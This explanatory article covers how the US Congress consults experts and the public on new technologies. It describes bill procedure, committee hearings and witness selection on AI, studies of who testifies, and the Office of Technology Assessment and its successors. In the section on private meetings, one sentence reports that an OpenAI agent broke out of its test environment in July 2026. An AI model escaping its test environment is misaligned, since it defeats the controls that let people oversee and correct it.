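# How Legislatures Consult Experts and the Public on New Technologies, and What the US Congress Has Done on AI

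## How a legislature asks for advice on a new technology

Legislative consultation means asking people outside a legislature for information or opinions before its members make law. Legislatures consult on most subjects, but they rely more on outsiders when the subject is a new technology, because few members have worked with it and the facts may change before a bill comes to a vote. The common methods are committee hearings, technical offices inside the legislature, temporary advisory commissions, meetings with invited speakers, calls for written comments, and panels of ordinary citizens.

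*Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a register that the Inter-Parliamentary Union updates every month, lists 68 countries whose parliaments had taken some action on artificial intelligence (AI) by May 2026. In March 2024 Australia's Senate set up a select committee, which took written submissions from individuals, held six public hearings and recommended in November that parliament legislate on high-risk uses. Austria's parliament commissioned a monitoring report from a technology assessment institute at the national academy of sciences. In Argentina, a committee of the lower house held round tables with entrepreneurs, researchers and officials. The United States Congress has used several such methods since 2018, and its procedures determine how much they can achieve.

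### The path of a bill

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and both must pass the same text before it can go to the president. Only a member can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker then refers it to the committee or committees responsible for its subject; Senate bills almost always go to a single committee. Much of what follows depends on one person. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair, who always comes from the majority party, picks the ones that get attention, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. (The service is Congress's own non-partisan research staff.)

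A chosen bill may get a hearing, at which invited witnesses make statements and answer members' questions. It then needs a markup, the meeting at which committee members propose changes to the text and vote on them. If a majority approves the bill, the committee reports it to the full chamber, where it joins a calendar of bills eligible for debate. Many bills never leave the calendar. In the House, majority party leaders largely decide which ones do. The House considers most of those under a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, members can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate, and stopping them usually takes 60 of the 100 senators.

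Once the chambers have agreed on one text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto but rarely do, so sponsors have reason to learn the president's position early. A bill that hasn't completed this process when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

A legislature can take outside advice on a bill at several points, nearly all of them optional. Before introducing one, members and their staff may talk to anyone they like, and some release a draft to see how people react. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would write existing federal programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt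 state laws for 3 years*. A safety group complained the same day that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

After a bill is referred to it, a committee may send the bill to the executive departments that know the subject for written evaluation. Each department typically passes a copy to the White House budget office, which checks the bill against the president's programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a 2006 guide for committee staff, lists this step before the hearing and also describes seminars and round tables where members question outsiders less formally. Staff also hold private briefings.

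A House committee must put the text of a bill online at least 24 hours before the markup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). An outside expert may therefore have only about a day to find a mistake and persuade a committee member to offer an amendment. From the markup on, outsiders have no formal occasion to speak and can influence the bill only through members, party leaders and the White House.

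Members may vote on a different text from the one witnesses discussed, because the chair can bring a new draft to the markup. A bill can also advance without a hearing. According to the 2006 guide, committees seldom skip hearings, but they have done so to save time or because they had already acted on a related bill in the previous Congress.

### The timing problem

A legislature also has to decide when to ask. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early stages, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

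A new technology's effects are hard to know early on because many appear only after people have built it in quantity and changed their habits around it. The later loss of control is largely political, because by then companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, adds that supporters and opponents are unequal from the start, since an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone.

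Some technologies have been regulated well, which the dilemma, taken literally, would make impossible. The UCLA article counts civilian nuclear power among the successes of risk management, although Collingridge thought that technology showed the problem most strongly. The article puts the projected radiation deaths from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania at zero, and those from Fukushima in 2011 at close to zero, although the Fukushima evacuation itself led to roughly fifty deaths. Chernobyl was far worse, with about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected later ones. The article attributes the generally good record to the small number of plants, their technically competent operators, and the several layers of protection in each plant. Pollution control succeeded because the chemicals leaving a factory's chimney were usually familiar even when the process was new, so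 regulators could understand the harm without fully understanding the innovation.

According to the same article, the harder cases are technologies with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, those whose risk depends on how people respond to them, and those with broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI has a good deal in common with the last two, since it has many uses and its effects on schools or elections depend heavily on how people use it. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, which makes that part of the industry more like nuclear power than like the car. The evidence so far leans towards the pessimistic reading. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that generative AI spread faster than policy could develop, and that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

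The dilemma means that a legislature's early witnesses must argue from forecasts and analogies, and that the people who know most about the technology are often those building it. Later witnesses have evidence, but more of them have something to lose. Collingridge thought the problem could be addressed. Genus and Stirling collect remedies from his work, including keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic. He also favoured decisions that are easy to correct. These remedies are a reason to consult repeatedly and to hear from experts who disagree.

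### Five questions to ask of any method

Consultation can also be an empty exercise. Genus and Stirling report criticism that public engagement on technology has often stayed at the margins while officials and funders made the important commitments elsewhere, and that events to which the organisers invite the public can reinforce choices already made. Five questions help to tell how far a given method is open to that criticism:

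- Who chooses the speakers?
- Are they experts, organised interests (companies, trade associations, unions and advocacy groups that speak for members or owners) or ordinary people speaking for themselves?
- What do the participants read beforehand?
- Is the session public?
- Must the legislature respond?

In an ordinary House committee hearing, the chair and staff in practice choose the witnesses, though the minority party has a right to call some of its own. Most witnesses are government officials, academics or representatives of organised interests. Citizens with direct experience of a problem also testify, but the committee invites them because it thinks their experience is relevant, not as a sample of the population.

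Before a hearing, legislators may receive a background memorandum, a briefing book and the witnesses' written statements. A witness gets a letter stating the purpose and subject of the hearing, perhaps with the bill and some press coverage. Nobody has to give the witness a balanced account of the arguments, although the organisers of a citizens' panel try to give one to their participants.

Hearings do well on openness. The committee must normally give a week's notice and admit the public and broadcasters, and it can close a hearing only by a recorded vote on limited grounds such as national security. Witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal grants and contracts from the past 36 months, payments from foreign governments, and any position as a director or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee posts their statements online no later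 than a day after they testify. Committees usually publish a transcript, although the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) notes that this is not strictly required.

The committee has no duty to respond to a witness's advice or explain why it rejected it, though its written report on a bill may summarise the hearings. If a committee breaks the House's hearing rules, one of its members can in some circumstances object on the House floor, but a witness cannot. These are House rules; the Senate and its committees write their own.

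### Congress and the executive agencies

Consultation works differently once a law has passed and an executive agency begins writing binding rules to fill in the detail. Section 553 of the 1946 *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, requires the agency to publish notice of a proposed rule and let interested persons submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider these submissions and include a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose in the final version. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days for comments and must respond to the "significant" ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2021). A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

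The Act's definition of an agency excludes Congress, which has no equivalent duty for bills. A company or private citizen who points out a flaw in a proposed rule can expect an answer, but may hear nothing after pointing out the same flaw in a bill to a congressional committee. One rationale for the difference is that members of Congress are elected and agency officials are not.

Section 553 does not require agencies to seek public comment on military and foreign affairs functions, grants and contracts, or general statements of policy, and an agency may skip the procedure for good cause. The section also does not apply when an agency publishes broad questions about AI without proposing a rule, so the agency does not have to answer the replies under Section 553, though they may be useful.

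### Main congressional efforts on AI, 2018 to December 2026

By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills across the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In the same week McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no certainty of a quick result. The main steps since 2018 were:

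- **August 2018:** Congress creates the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body, in the annual defence act.
- **January 2021:** The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, becomes law as part of another defence act.
- **March 2021:** The commission delivers its final report.
- **May 2023:** Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and proposes licences for powerful models.
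- **September to December 2023:** Senators hold nine closed AI Insight Forums with invited speakers.
- **February 2024:** House leaders of both parties set up a task force on AI.
- **May 2024:** The senators behind the forums publish a policy roadmap.
- **December 2024:** The House task force publishes its report.
- **May 2025:** The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones.
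- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **June 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft, with its three-year override of state laws.
- **September 2026:** Senate negotiators seek a duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
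- **December 2026:** The 119th Congress enters its last weeks; any AI bill it does not pass lapses when the term ends in early January 2027.

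## Committee hearings and who is invited to testify

Hearings are the main formal way congressional committees gather information. The Congressional Research Service sorts them into three kinds. Legislative hearings deal with a bill or a subject on which Congress may legislate, oversight hearings review how a law or federal programme is working, and investigative hearings look into suspected wrongdoing. One hearing can serve two of these purposes. The Senate's best-known series on AI was titled "Oversight of AI", but much of the discussion was about laws Congress might write.

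### Choosing the witnesses

Nobody can testify without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates, often interview them, and consider which viewpoints the committee should hear. Committees can invite any number of witnesses. They usually try to hear a range of views, but they don't have to. A Senate committee may invite only people who share a particular opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Some committees have stricter rules. The Senate Finance Committee tells its staff to aim for a balance of views early in a series of hearings, and lets every member choose witnesses.

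Most people invited to testify accept, since a hearing is a good opportunity to publicise their views. If someone declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. Committees mostly use subpoenas in investigations, however.

The committee also decides who speaks when. Members of Congress and senior officials normally go first, and staff sometimes include a celebrity to attract press coverage. Staff may also schedule a witness to respond to the previous one, or seat people who disagree on the same panel.

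The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 gave the minority party in the House a formal right to call witnesses. If a majority of a committee's minority members ask the chair before the hearing ends, they can choose the witnesses for at least one day of hearings. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations. Minorities rarely invoke either rule, because the two parties' staff normally agree on the witness list. The Congressional Research Service describes the House rule as a "backstop" in case the majority refuses to agree. The minority on the House Financial Services Committee invoked it in April 2017, and the committee held an extra day of hearings on a finance bill.

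Even then, the majority keeps considerable control. The chair sets the date and place and decides whether the minority's witnesses appear individually or as a panel. The chair has no firm deadline for holding the extra day, according to Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained* (2019). The majority can also vote to adjourn if it finds the testimony irrelevant.

When the parties settle the witness list informally, the minority's share depends on the committee. House Rules Committee Democrats (2011) reported that some committees gave the minority a third of the witnesses and others gave it one on each panel. Committees also differed on whether an official from the president's administration counted toward the minority's share.

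### Testimony, questions and the record

Witnesses submit a written statement before they speak. Senate rules require it at least a day ahead, and individual Senate committees usually ask for it 24 to 72 hours before the hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Committee leaders can waive the requirement, for instance when they invite a witness at short notice. Senate committees seldom limit the statement's length, so it can include far more detail than the witness's few minutes of speech.

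At a House science committee hearing on AI in June 2023, each of the five witnesses had five minutes to speak (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, used his five minutes to make five proposals, which left about a minute for each. They included having companies report very large AI training runs, such as those involving more than 10^26 computing operations, and offering prizes for safety research.

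After witnesses give their statements, each member of a House committee may question each of them for five minutes. The committee usually alternates between the parties, calling members by seniority or, under the "early bird" rule, in order of arrival. It can then allow up to an hour of further questioning, divided equally between the parties, and can let staff ask the questions. Senate rules set no time limit, although several committees have adopted five minutes for the first round. Staff often draft questions in advance, and senators often send more afterwards for written answers. Committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings.

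Five minutes leave little time to follow up a technical answer, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, considered hearings insufficient for AI. Members also use the time to make speeches or draw attention to the other party's failings. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) tested how partisan the questions are by training software on the transcripts of 16,130 hearings from 2003 to 2022 to guess a member's party from the words of a question. The software was right 59% of the time, 8% above always guessing the more common party. Its accuracy was above 70% in some committees and little better than chance in others. The wording of most questions therefore reveals little about the member's party, though a member can use a question to make a speech without sounding partisan.

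A Senate committee must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. The official transcript can take much longer. Rudra and colleagues found that transcripts appear on the government's publishing site two months to two years after a hearing. A two-year Congress may therefore end before the transcript of one of its AI hearings is published. People who were not invited to testify may still have letters and statements included in the published volume, but members can't question them and may never read what they sent.

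### Who testified from 1960 to 2018

The fullest evidence on witness lists comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You. They compiled data on 74,082 committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018 and their 755,540 witnesses, whom they sorted into 18 types by employer or organisation. The shares below cover the 732,021 witnesses whose affiliation they could establish.

| Type of witness | Share of witnesses (%) |
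|---|---|
| Government officials (federal departments and agencies) | 24.98 |
| State and local government | 10.56 |
| Congress and its own agencies | 9.81 |
| Membership associations, such as veterans' groups | 9.44 |
| Corporations | 8.85 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.45 |
| Non-profit organisations | 7.52 |
| Trade associations | 6.48 |
| Citizens without an organisation | 2.77 |
| Labour unions | 2.29 |
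| Eight smaller types combined | 8.86 |

Corporations, trade associations and farm groups, which Ban and colleagues treat together as business, supplied about 17% of witnesses, more than seven times the unions' share. Ordinary citizens made up about 3%. Business had a larger presence at the hearings of some committees, including Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology policy in the House. Officials dominated the witness lists of the committees on the armed forces and foreign affairs.

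Congress now hears far fewer witnesses than it did in the late 1970s. The House alone heard 29,665 in the Congress of 1977 to 1979, and by one estimate the number testifying has since fallen to around a fifth of its peak. Incomplete records for 2017 and 2018 exaggerate the fall a little. Likely causes include a 1995 cut in the number of subcommittees and a shift of power from committee chairs to party leaders. With fewer witnesses to invite, a chair's preferences have more effect on what the committee hears.

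The study also shows that the mix of witnesses changes as a proposal develops. In House legislative hearings where a committee was exploring a subject without a bill, officials, researchers and corporations made up a larger share of the witnesses. When there was a bill, committees invited more people and a wider mix of them, with larger shares for unions, trade associations and membership associations.

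The authors' explanation is that a chair who has not yet taken a position wants expertise, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will support or oppose it. If they are right, groups that represent workers or members tend to testify after the main policy decisions have been made. Researchers benefit from being invited earlier, but so do companies.

One study compared what different types of witness contribute by counting words associated with analysis in the transcripts of House hearings from 1997 to 2016. Officials and researchers used such words most, and citizens and religious representatives least. The gap was modest, with an official using about 32 more of these words than a citizen over 1,923 words, the average for a witness. The count also doesn't measure whether a statement was true or useful. A patient wrongly denied treatment by an insurer's software may use few analytical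 words and still tell the committee something it could not learn from an official.

Party politics also affects who is invited. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses who were officials fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share who were researchers rose by two. Resources matter as well. Committees that had relied on Congress's Office of Technology Assessment invited fewer researchers after it closed in 1995.

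These figures are limited as evidence of bias because affiliation is a poor guide to a person's opinions, and the paper deliberately does not use it as one. For example, a think tank that wants strict rules and one that wants none fall into the same category.

### The Senate Judiciary hearings on AI, 2023–2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one at which Sam Altman testified. The first three were about general rules and legislation, and the others were about journalism, faked election material and the views of people who had worked at AI companies.

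Leach first recorded who each witness worked for, then marked passages of about three lines in 15 hours of testimony and grouped them by theme. Leach was looking for beliefs that people from the technology industry voiced and senators took up, and identified three.

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman said that OpenAI hoped to build tools that would help with climate change and curing cancer, and acknowledged that its current systems could not do so. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, mentioned both among AI's productive uses and left out the qualification.
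- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Blumenthal thought that a pause in development, which some experts had called for, was not going to happen.
- **American AI serves American values.** Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach. Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

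In Leach's view, these beliefs took the place of evidence, made slowing the technology seem unrealistic, and drew attention away from existing harms such as energy use and discrimination.

The quotations support the claim that witnesses and senators talked in similar ways, but they are weaker evidence that the witnesses persuaded the senators. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, two hearings before Dally did. Coons also made his remark at the first hearing, and Gupta appeared at the fifth. Both sides may have been repeating what people in Washington were already saying about AI.

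Leach also worked alone, so no second reader checked the themes by coding the same passages. The paper is openly critical. Leach set out to look for industry framings and regards much of the talk about AI's potential as hype, so optimistic remarks were likely to be counted as misunderstandings. The paper has no tally of how often each belief came up, and it gives little space to testimony pointing the other way, such as Altman's call for licences, which was hardly a hands-off position. Leach mentions only in a footnote that two of the academic witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

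The paper is inconsistent about the number of witnesses. Leach gives a total of 21 in describing the method, but later puts industry representatives at ten of sixteen participants. Appendix A lists 21 people with a category for each, and counting from it gives the following:

- eight from the technology industry alone
- three with both a technology industry label and an academic or research one
- two who had formerly been in the technology industry
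- three from media companies and their trade associations
- three academics with no other label
- one state official
- one academic who had formerly worked in civil society

The technology industry's share is therefore 38% if only the first group counts, 52% with the people who have two labels, and 62% with the former insiders as well. The 62% figure is misleading because it counts people like William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, as speaking for the industry. Even 38% is more than four times the corporate share in the 1960–2018 data. The comparison is rough, since one study covers 21 people and the other more than 700,000, and they use different categories.

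Other differences from the historical pattern are just as large. Federal, state and local officials made up over a third of witnesses from 1960 to 2018, but the only one at these hearings was New Hampshire's secretary of state, who testified at the one on elections. Nobody testified for a union or as an ordinary member of the public.

### Other AI hearings

The House science committee's June 2023 hearing had a more academic witness list than the Judiciary series. Three of the five witnesses came from RAND, Harvard University and a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The other two were Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, and Shahin Farshchi of the investment firm Lux Capital. The chair said when introducing the witnesses that Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round, so the two business witnesses shared a financial interest.

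In March 2026 a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Three of the four witnesses came from companies: Rad AI, which makes medical software, Agility Robotics, and the industrial software division of Siemens. The fourth, Mark Muro, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*.

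The company witnesses described what their products could do. Brittany Ng of Siemens reported a 50% cut in machine downtime and asked senators to treat industrial AI differently from consumer AI in any new rules. Muro was less optimistic, but his complaint was that the government had spent too little on AI research. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that wanted formal safety standards, was not on the panel and sent the committee written comments the day before the hearing.

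House committees invited the same analyst from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, to three AI hearings between April and June 2025. The analyst appeared before a science subcommittee, an Energy and Commerce subcommittee and the full Oversight Committee. The hearings covered competition with China, European and state regulation, and the government's use of AI.

At the first two hearings, the analyst argued for overriding or suspending state AI laws. The second took place on 21 May, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on such laws, which the Senate later dropped. The stated focus of that hearing was the European Union's AI rules, possible discrimination against American firms, and the growing number of state bills, so a witness who thought the states were doing useful work would have had to argue against the premise of the session.

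In Ban and colleagues' categories, the analyst would count as a researcher, as would a university computer scientist. Counting the company employees who testify can therefore understate how much testimony supports positions companies favour.

Two of the five witnesses at the House hearing in 2023 came from business, as did three of the four at the Senate hearing in 2026. Two hearings are too few to show a trend, and the subjects differed. The 2023 committee asked how the country should support AI research and development, while the 2026 subcommittee asked about practical uses in hospitals and factories. The choice of subject largely determined who would seem qualified to testify.

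### The charge of industry dominance

Critics such as Leach object that companies with money at stake are defining both the problem and the acceptable solutions. Defenders usually reply that legislators need to hear from the people who build the systems, because much of what those people know is not public. Frank Lucas, the Republican who chaired the 2023 House hearing, said that Congress could not shape the technology alone and needed universities, the private sector and open-source developers. Ban and colleagues' finding that both researchers and companies appear more often at exploratory hearings is consistent with this reply, since a committee that only wanted a show of support would have less reason to invite researchers.

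The reply justifies inviting developers, but not giving them most of the seats. Former employees know a good deal about how companies work, and the Judiciary subcommittee devoted a hearing to people with that kind of experience. Independent researchers can make detailed technical proposals, as Matheny did. Committees can also subpoena documents that a company won't volunteer.

Technical knowledge does not settle every question before a committee. At the March 2026 hearing, Rad AI's chief innovation officer told senators that AI would not replace physicians, but the panel included no physician to respond. It also included no factory worker to comment on Siemens's figures.

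Industry witnesses often want different things. Farshchi told the House committee that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could use their control of computing power to entrench themselves, and asked for public computing resources to help smaller rivals. The media executives at the Judiciary hearing on journalism represented businesses that compete with AI companies for readers and object to the use of their articles as training material. A committee can learn a lot from companies that disagree if it invites them together.

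Companies that testify at hearings do not always get what they ask for. By September 2026, AI executives were publicly calling for regulation while Congress and President Trump were in no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). This is weak evidence against the idea that the industry controls Congress, because an executive can support regulation in general and resist most particular rules. At the first Judiciary hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI and none for the technology itself.

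The evidence better supports a narrower complaint, that witness lists leave out people who use AI at work or live with its effects. Few of them testified at the 2023–2026 hearings described here. Developers' technical knowledge is no reason to exclude them, and adding one or two to a panel would be easy.

Witness lists also leave out private meetings. According to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in July 2026, days after an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment. People worried about AI also meet lawmakers privately. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and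 the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). The rules on minority witnesses, advance statements and published transcripts do not apply to these meetings.

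## Technical advisers inside the legislature

A legislature can also employ its own experts, who answer to its members and have no product to sell. The US Congress did so from 1972 to 1995 through the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Technology assessment means studying a technology's likely effects, good and bad, to inform policymakers. Congress still receives such studies, but from agencies that mainly do other work.

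Dissatisfaction with hearings helped create the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that the president could call on the whole scientific community, while committees often took expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend its budget. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, records similar complaints up to the House debate of 1972, when Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts. Others thought existing congressional staff could do the job for less money, an objection raised again in 1995.

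### How OTA worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policies. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each Congress. The board appointed a director for up to six years, who sat on the board as a nonvoting member. It could also ask an advisory council to review the office's work. The council had ten members from outside government, plus the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office.

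Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not commission studies, and some critics thought OTA served too few people as a result.

OTA published about 750 reports, papers and other documents. In its last decade the law limited it to 143 employees, so it relied heavily on contractors for specialist knowledge. Its publications were typically 100 to 300 pages long, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025).

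The reports set out policy options and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has contrasted this approach with that of the National Academies, scientific bodies that also advise the government and usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation. Peha thinks many members of Congress don't want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of the pros and cons.

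### One study from request to use

In the early 1980s the main federal wiretap law dated from 1968 and protected only communications that a person could overhear. It did not clearly cover email, data sent between computers or calls on mobile phones. A House Judiciary subcommittee and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine the problem as part of a larger assessment of the government's use of information technology. OTA published *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* in 1985 in response.

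A political scientist from Cornell University chaired the project's 20-member advisory panel. The other members included a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), retired employees of the computer companies IBM and Sperry, a state finance official and the director of Atlanta's public library. Staff and contractors wrote working papers, and OTA held a workshop at which officials from the FBI, the Customs Service and Army counterintelligence met defence lawyers, a magistrate, academics and another ACLU representative. OTA also sent a questionnaire to federal agencies and got replies from 142 of their component offices.

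The advisory panel, the Justice Department and reviewers from business, universities and civil liberties groups then commented on a draft. OTA took sole responsibility for the final text. The board approved the text for release, but its members did not necessarily agree with it.

OTA found that 35 of the 142 offices were using or planning to use electronic surveillance. Agencies reported 85 computer systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence, which held about 288 million records on 114 million people. None of the operators supplied the statistics OTA wanted on the records' accuracy. OTA also identified five stages at which somebody could intercept an email, from the sender's terminal to the provider's stored copies, and concluded that the law gave little or no protection at most of them.

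It gave Congress four main options:

- do nothing, and leave the question to judges and officials
- extend the 1968 law to the new technologies, for example by giving email the same protection as first-class post
- set up new controls on government databases, such as a data protection board
- amend the 1984 law on computer fraud

The list was not strictly neutral, because OTA added that doing nothing would prolong the confusion and ignore judges' requests for guidance. The press took the study as advice. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that Congress had been told new laws were needed.

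Congress passed a law a year later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), quotes OTA's conclusion that email was "legally as well as technically vulnerable to unauthorized surveillance". But the committee traces the idea for the bill to a letter that Senator Patrick Leahy sent the attorney general in 1984, not to the study. Leahy and Robert Kastenmeier, who chaired the House subcommittee that had requested the study, introduced matching bills on 19 September 1985, a month before OTA published it.

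Kastenmeier's subcommittee may have seen OTA's findings in draft, though the Senate report does not mention this. But the bill's Senate sponsors rewrote it in 1986 mainly to satisfy the Justice Department and radio hobbyists, who worried that accidentally tuning in to a private call might be a crime. The final bill resembled OTA's second option and did not create a data protection board. OTA helped the sponsors persuade colleagues by giving them an independent account, written with help from both the FBI and the ACLU, of a problem they already wanted to solve.

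### The closure in 1995

One of the three main complaints from OTA's critics was that it worked too slowly. A study could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, recalled that too many reports arrived after Congress had made its decision.

OTA also faced accusations of political bias. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Three reviewers had backed the disputed study, but OTA's director had chosen them, and Heritage thought they were unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, replied that the technology would not work as claimed and OTA had said so. An accurate finding against a president's favourite programme can look like bias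 to that president's party, even when the agency has a balanced board.

The most influential complaint against the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Republicans had won control of Congress and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress's own budget. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while closing OTA was still a proposal, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee as saying that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, acknowledged that OTA had done a good job but said that other agencies did the same work.

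Some Republicans defended the office. Senator Charles Grassley, who had sat on its board since 1987, argued that without it Congress would depend on organisations with a stake in the programmes under discussion. He also pointed out that 58% of OTA's staff had doctorates in science and engineering, while only 4% of GAO's staff had a doctorate in any subject. In the House, Henry Hyde supported a compromise that would have cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved what remained into the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the merger would harm the Service, and the transfer never happened.

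The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed on 29 September 1995, according to the office's *The OTA Legacy*. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, blamed the rush to cut spending more than any failing of the office, which was small and had few people to defend it. Later events also count against the argument that OTA duplicated GAO's work, since Congress needed to pay GAO in 2001 to try out its first technology assessment.

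### What happened to the witness lists

Ban and colleagues, who compiled the data on witnesses from 1960 to 2018, also measured one effect of OTA's closure. Between 1990 and 1995, the House committees on energy and commerce and on science requested 55 OTA reports, while the Small Business Committee requested one. The researchers compared the first two committees with committees that had made little use of OTA, over three Congresses before the closure and three after. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all committees equally.

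Before 1995, people from think tanks and universities made up an average of 7.3% of witnesses. In the two committees that had relied on OTA, their share then fell by at least 24% relative to the other committees, or nearly two percentage points, and stayed lower in the following Congresses. The total number of witnesses per hearing also fell, but only briefly.

Surprisingly, committees that lost their in-house experts did not invite more from outside. Ban and colleagues suggest that they could not, because Congress cut their staff at the same time, and staff find and prepare technical witnesses. This fits the idea that a committee needs inside expertise to use outside expertise, since somebody has to know which researchers to call.

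The evidence is fairly thin, however. The affected group has only two committees, and both also had new Republican chairs in 1995, whose preferences may explain part of the fall. The category of think tanks and universities also covers more than technical experts, since it includes economists and lawyers as well as engineers.

### GAO and the Congressional Research Service

GAO's first technology assessment covered biometrics for border control, such as fingerprint and face recognition. GAO held two meetings with 35 outside experts and published the results in November 2002. It produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, and by September 2025 it had published close to 40 more assessments.

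The team's work on AI includes a 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment, as well as direct advice to members and their staff. It also writes two-page briefings called Spotlights, including one in September 2025 on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A separate series covers technologies that could affect Americans within ten years. These shorter products partly answer the old complaint that OTA was slow, though two pages leave room for little more than defining the subject and listing the questions.

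The Congressional Research Service covers every subject before Congress. Its analysts answer members' questions and write background reports, including one in June 2025 that compared how the United States and other countries regulate AI. They can reply quickly, but they do not normally convene panels of outsiders for a report.

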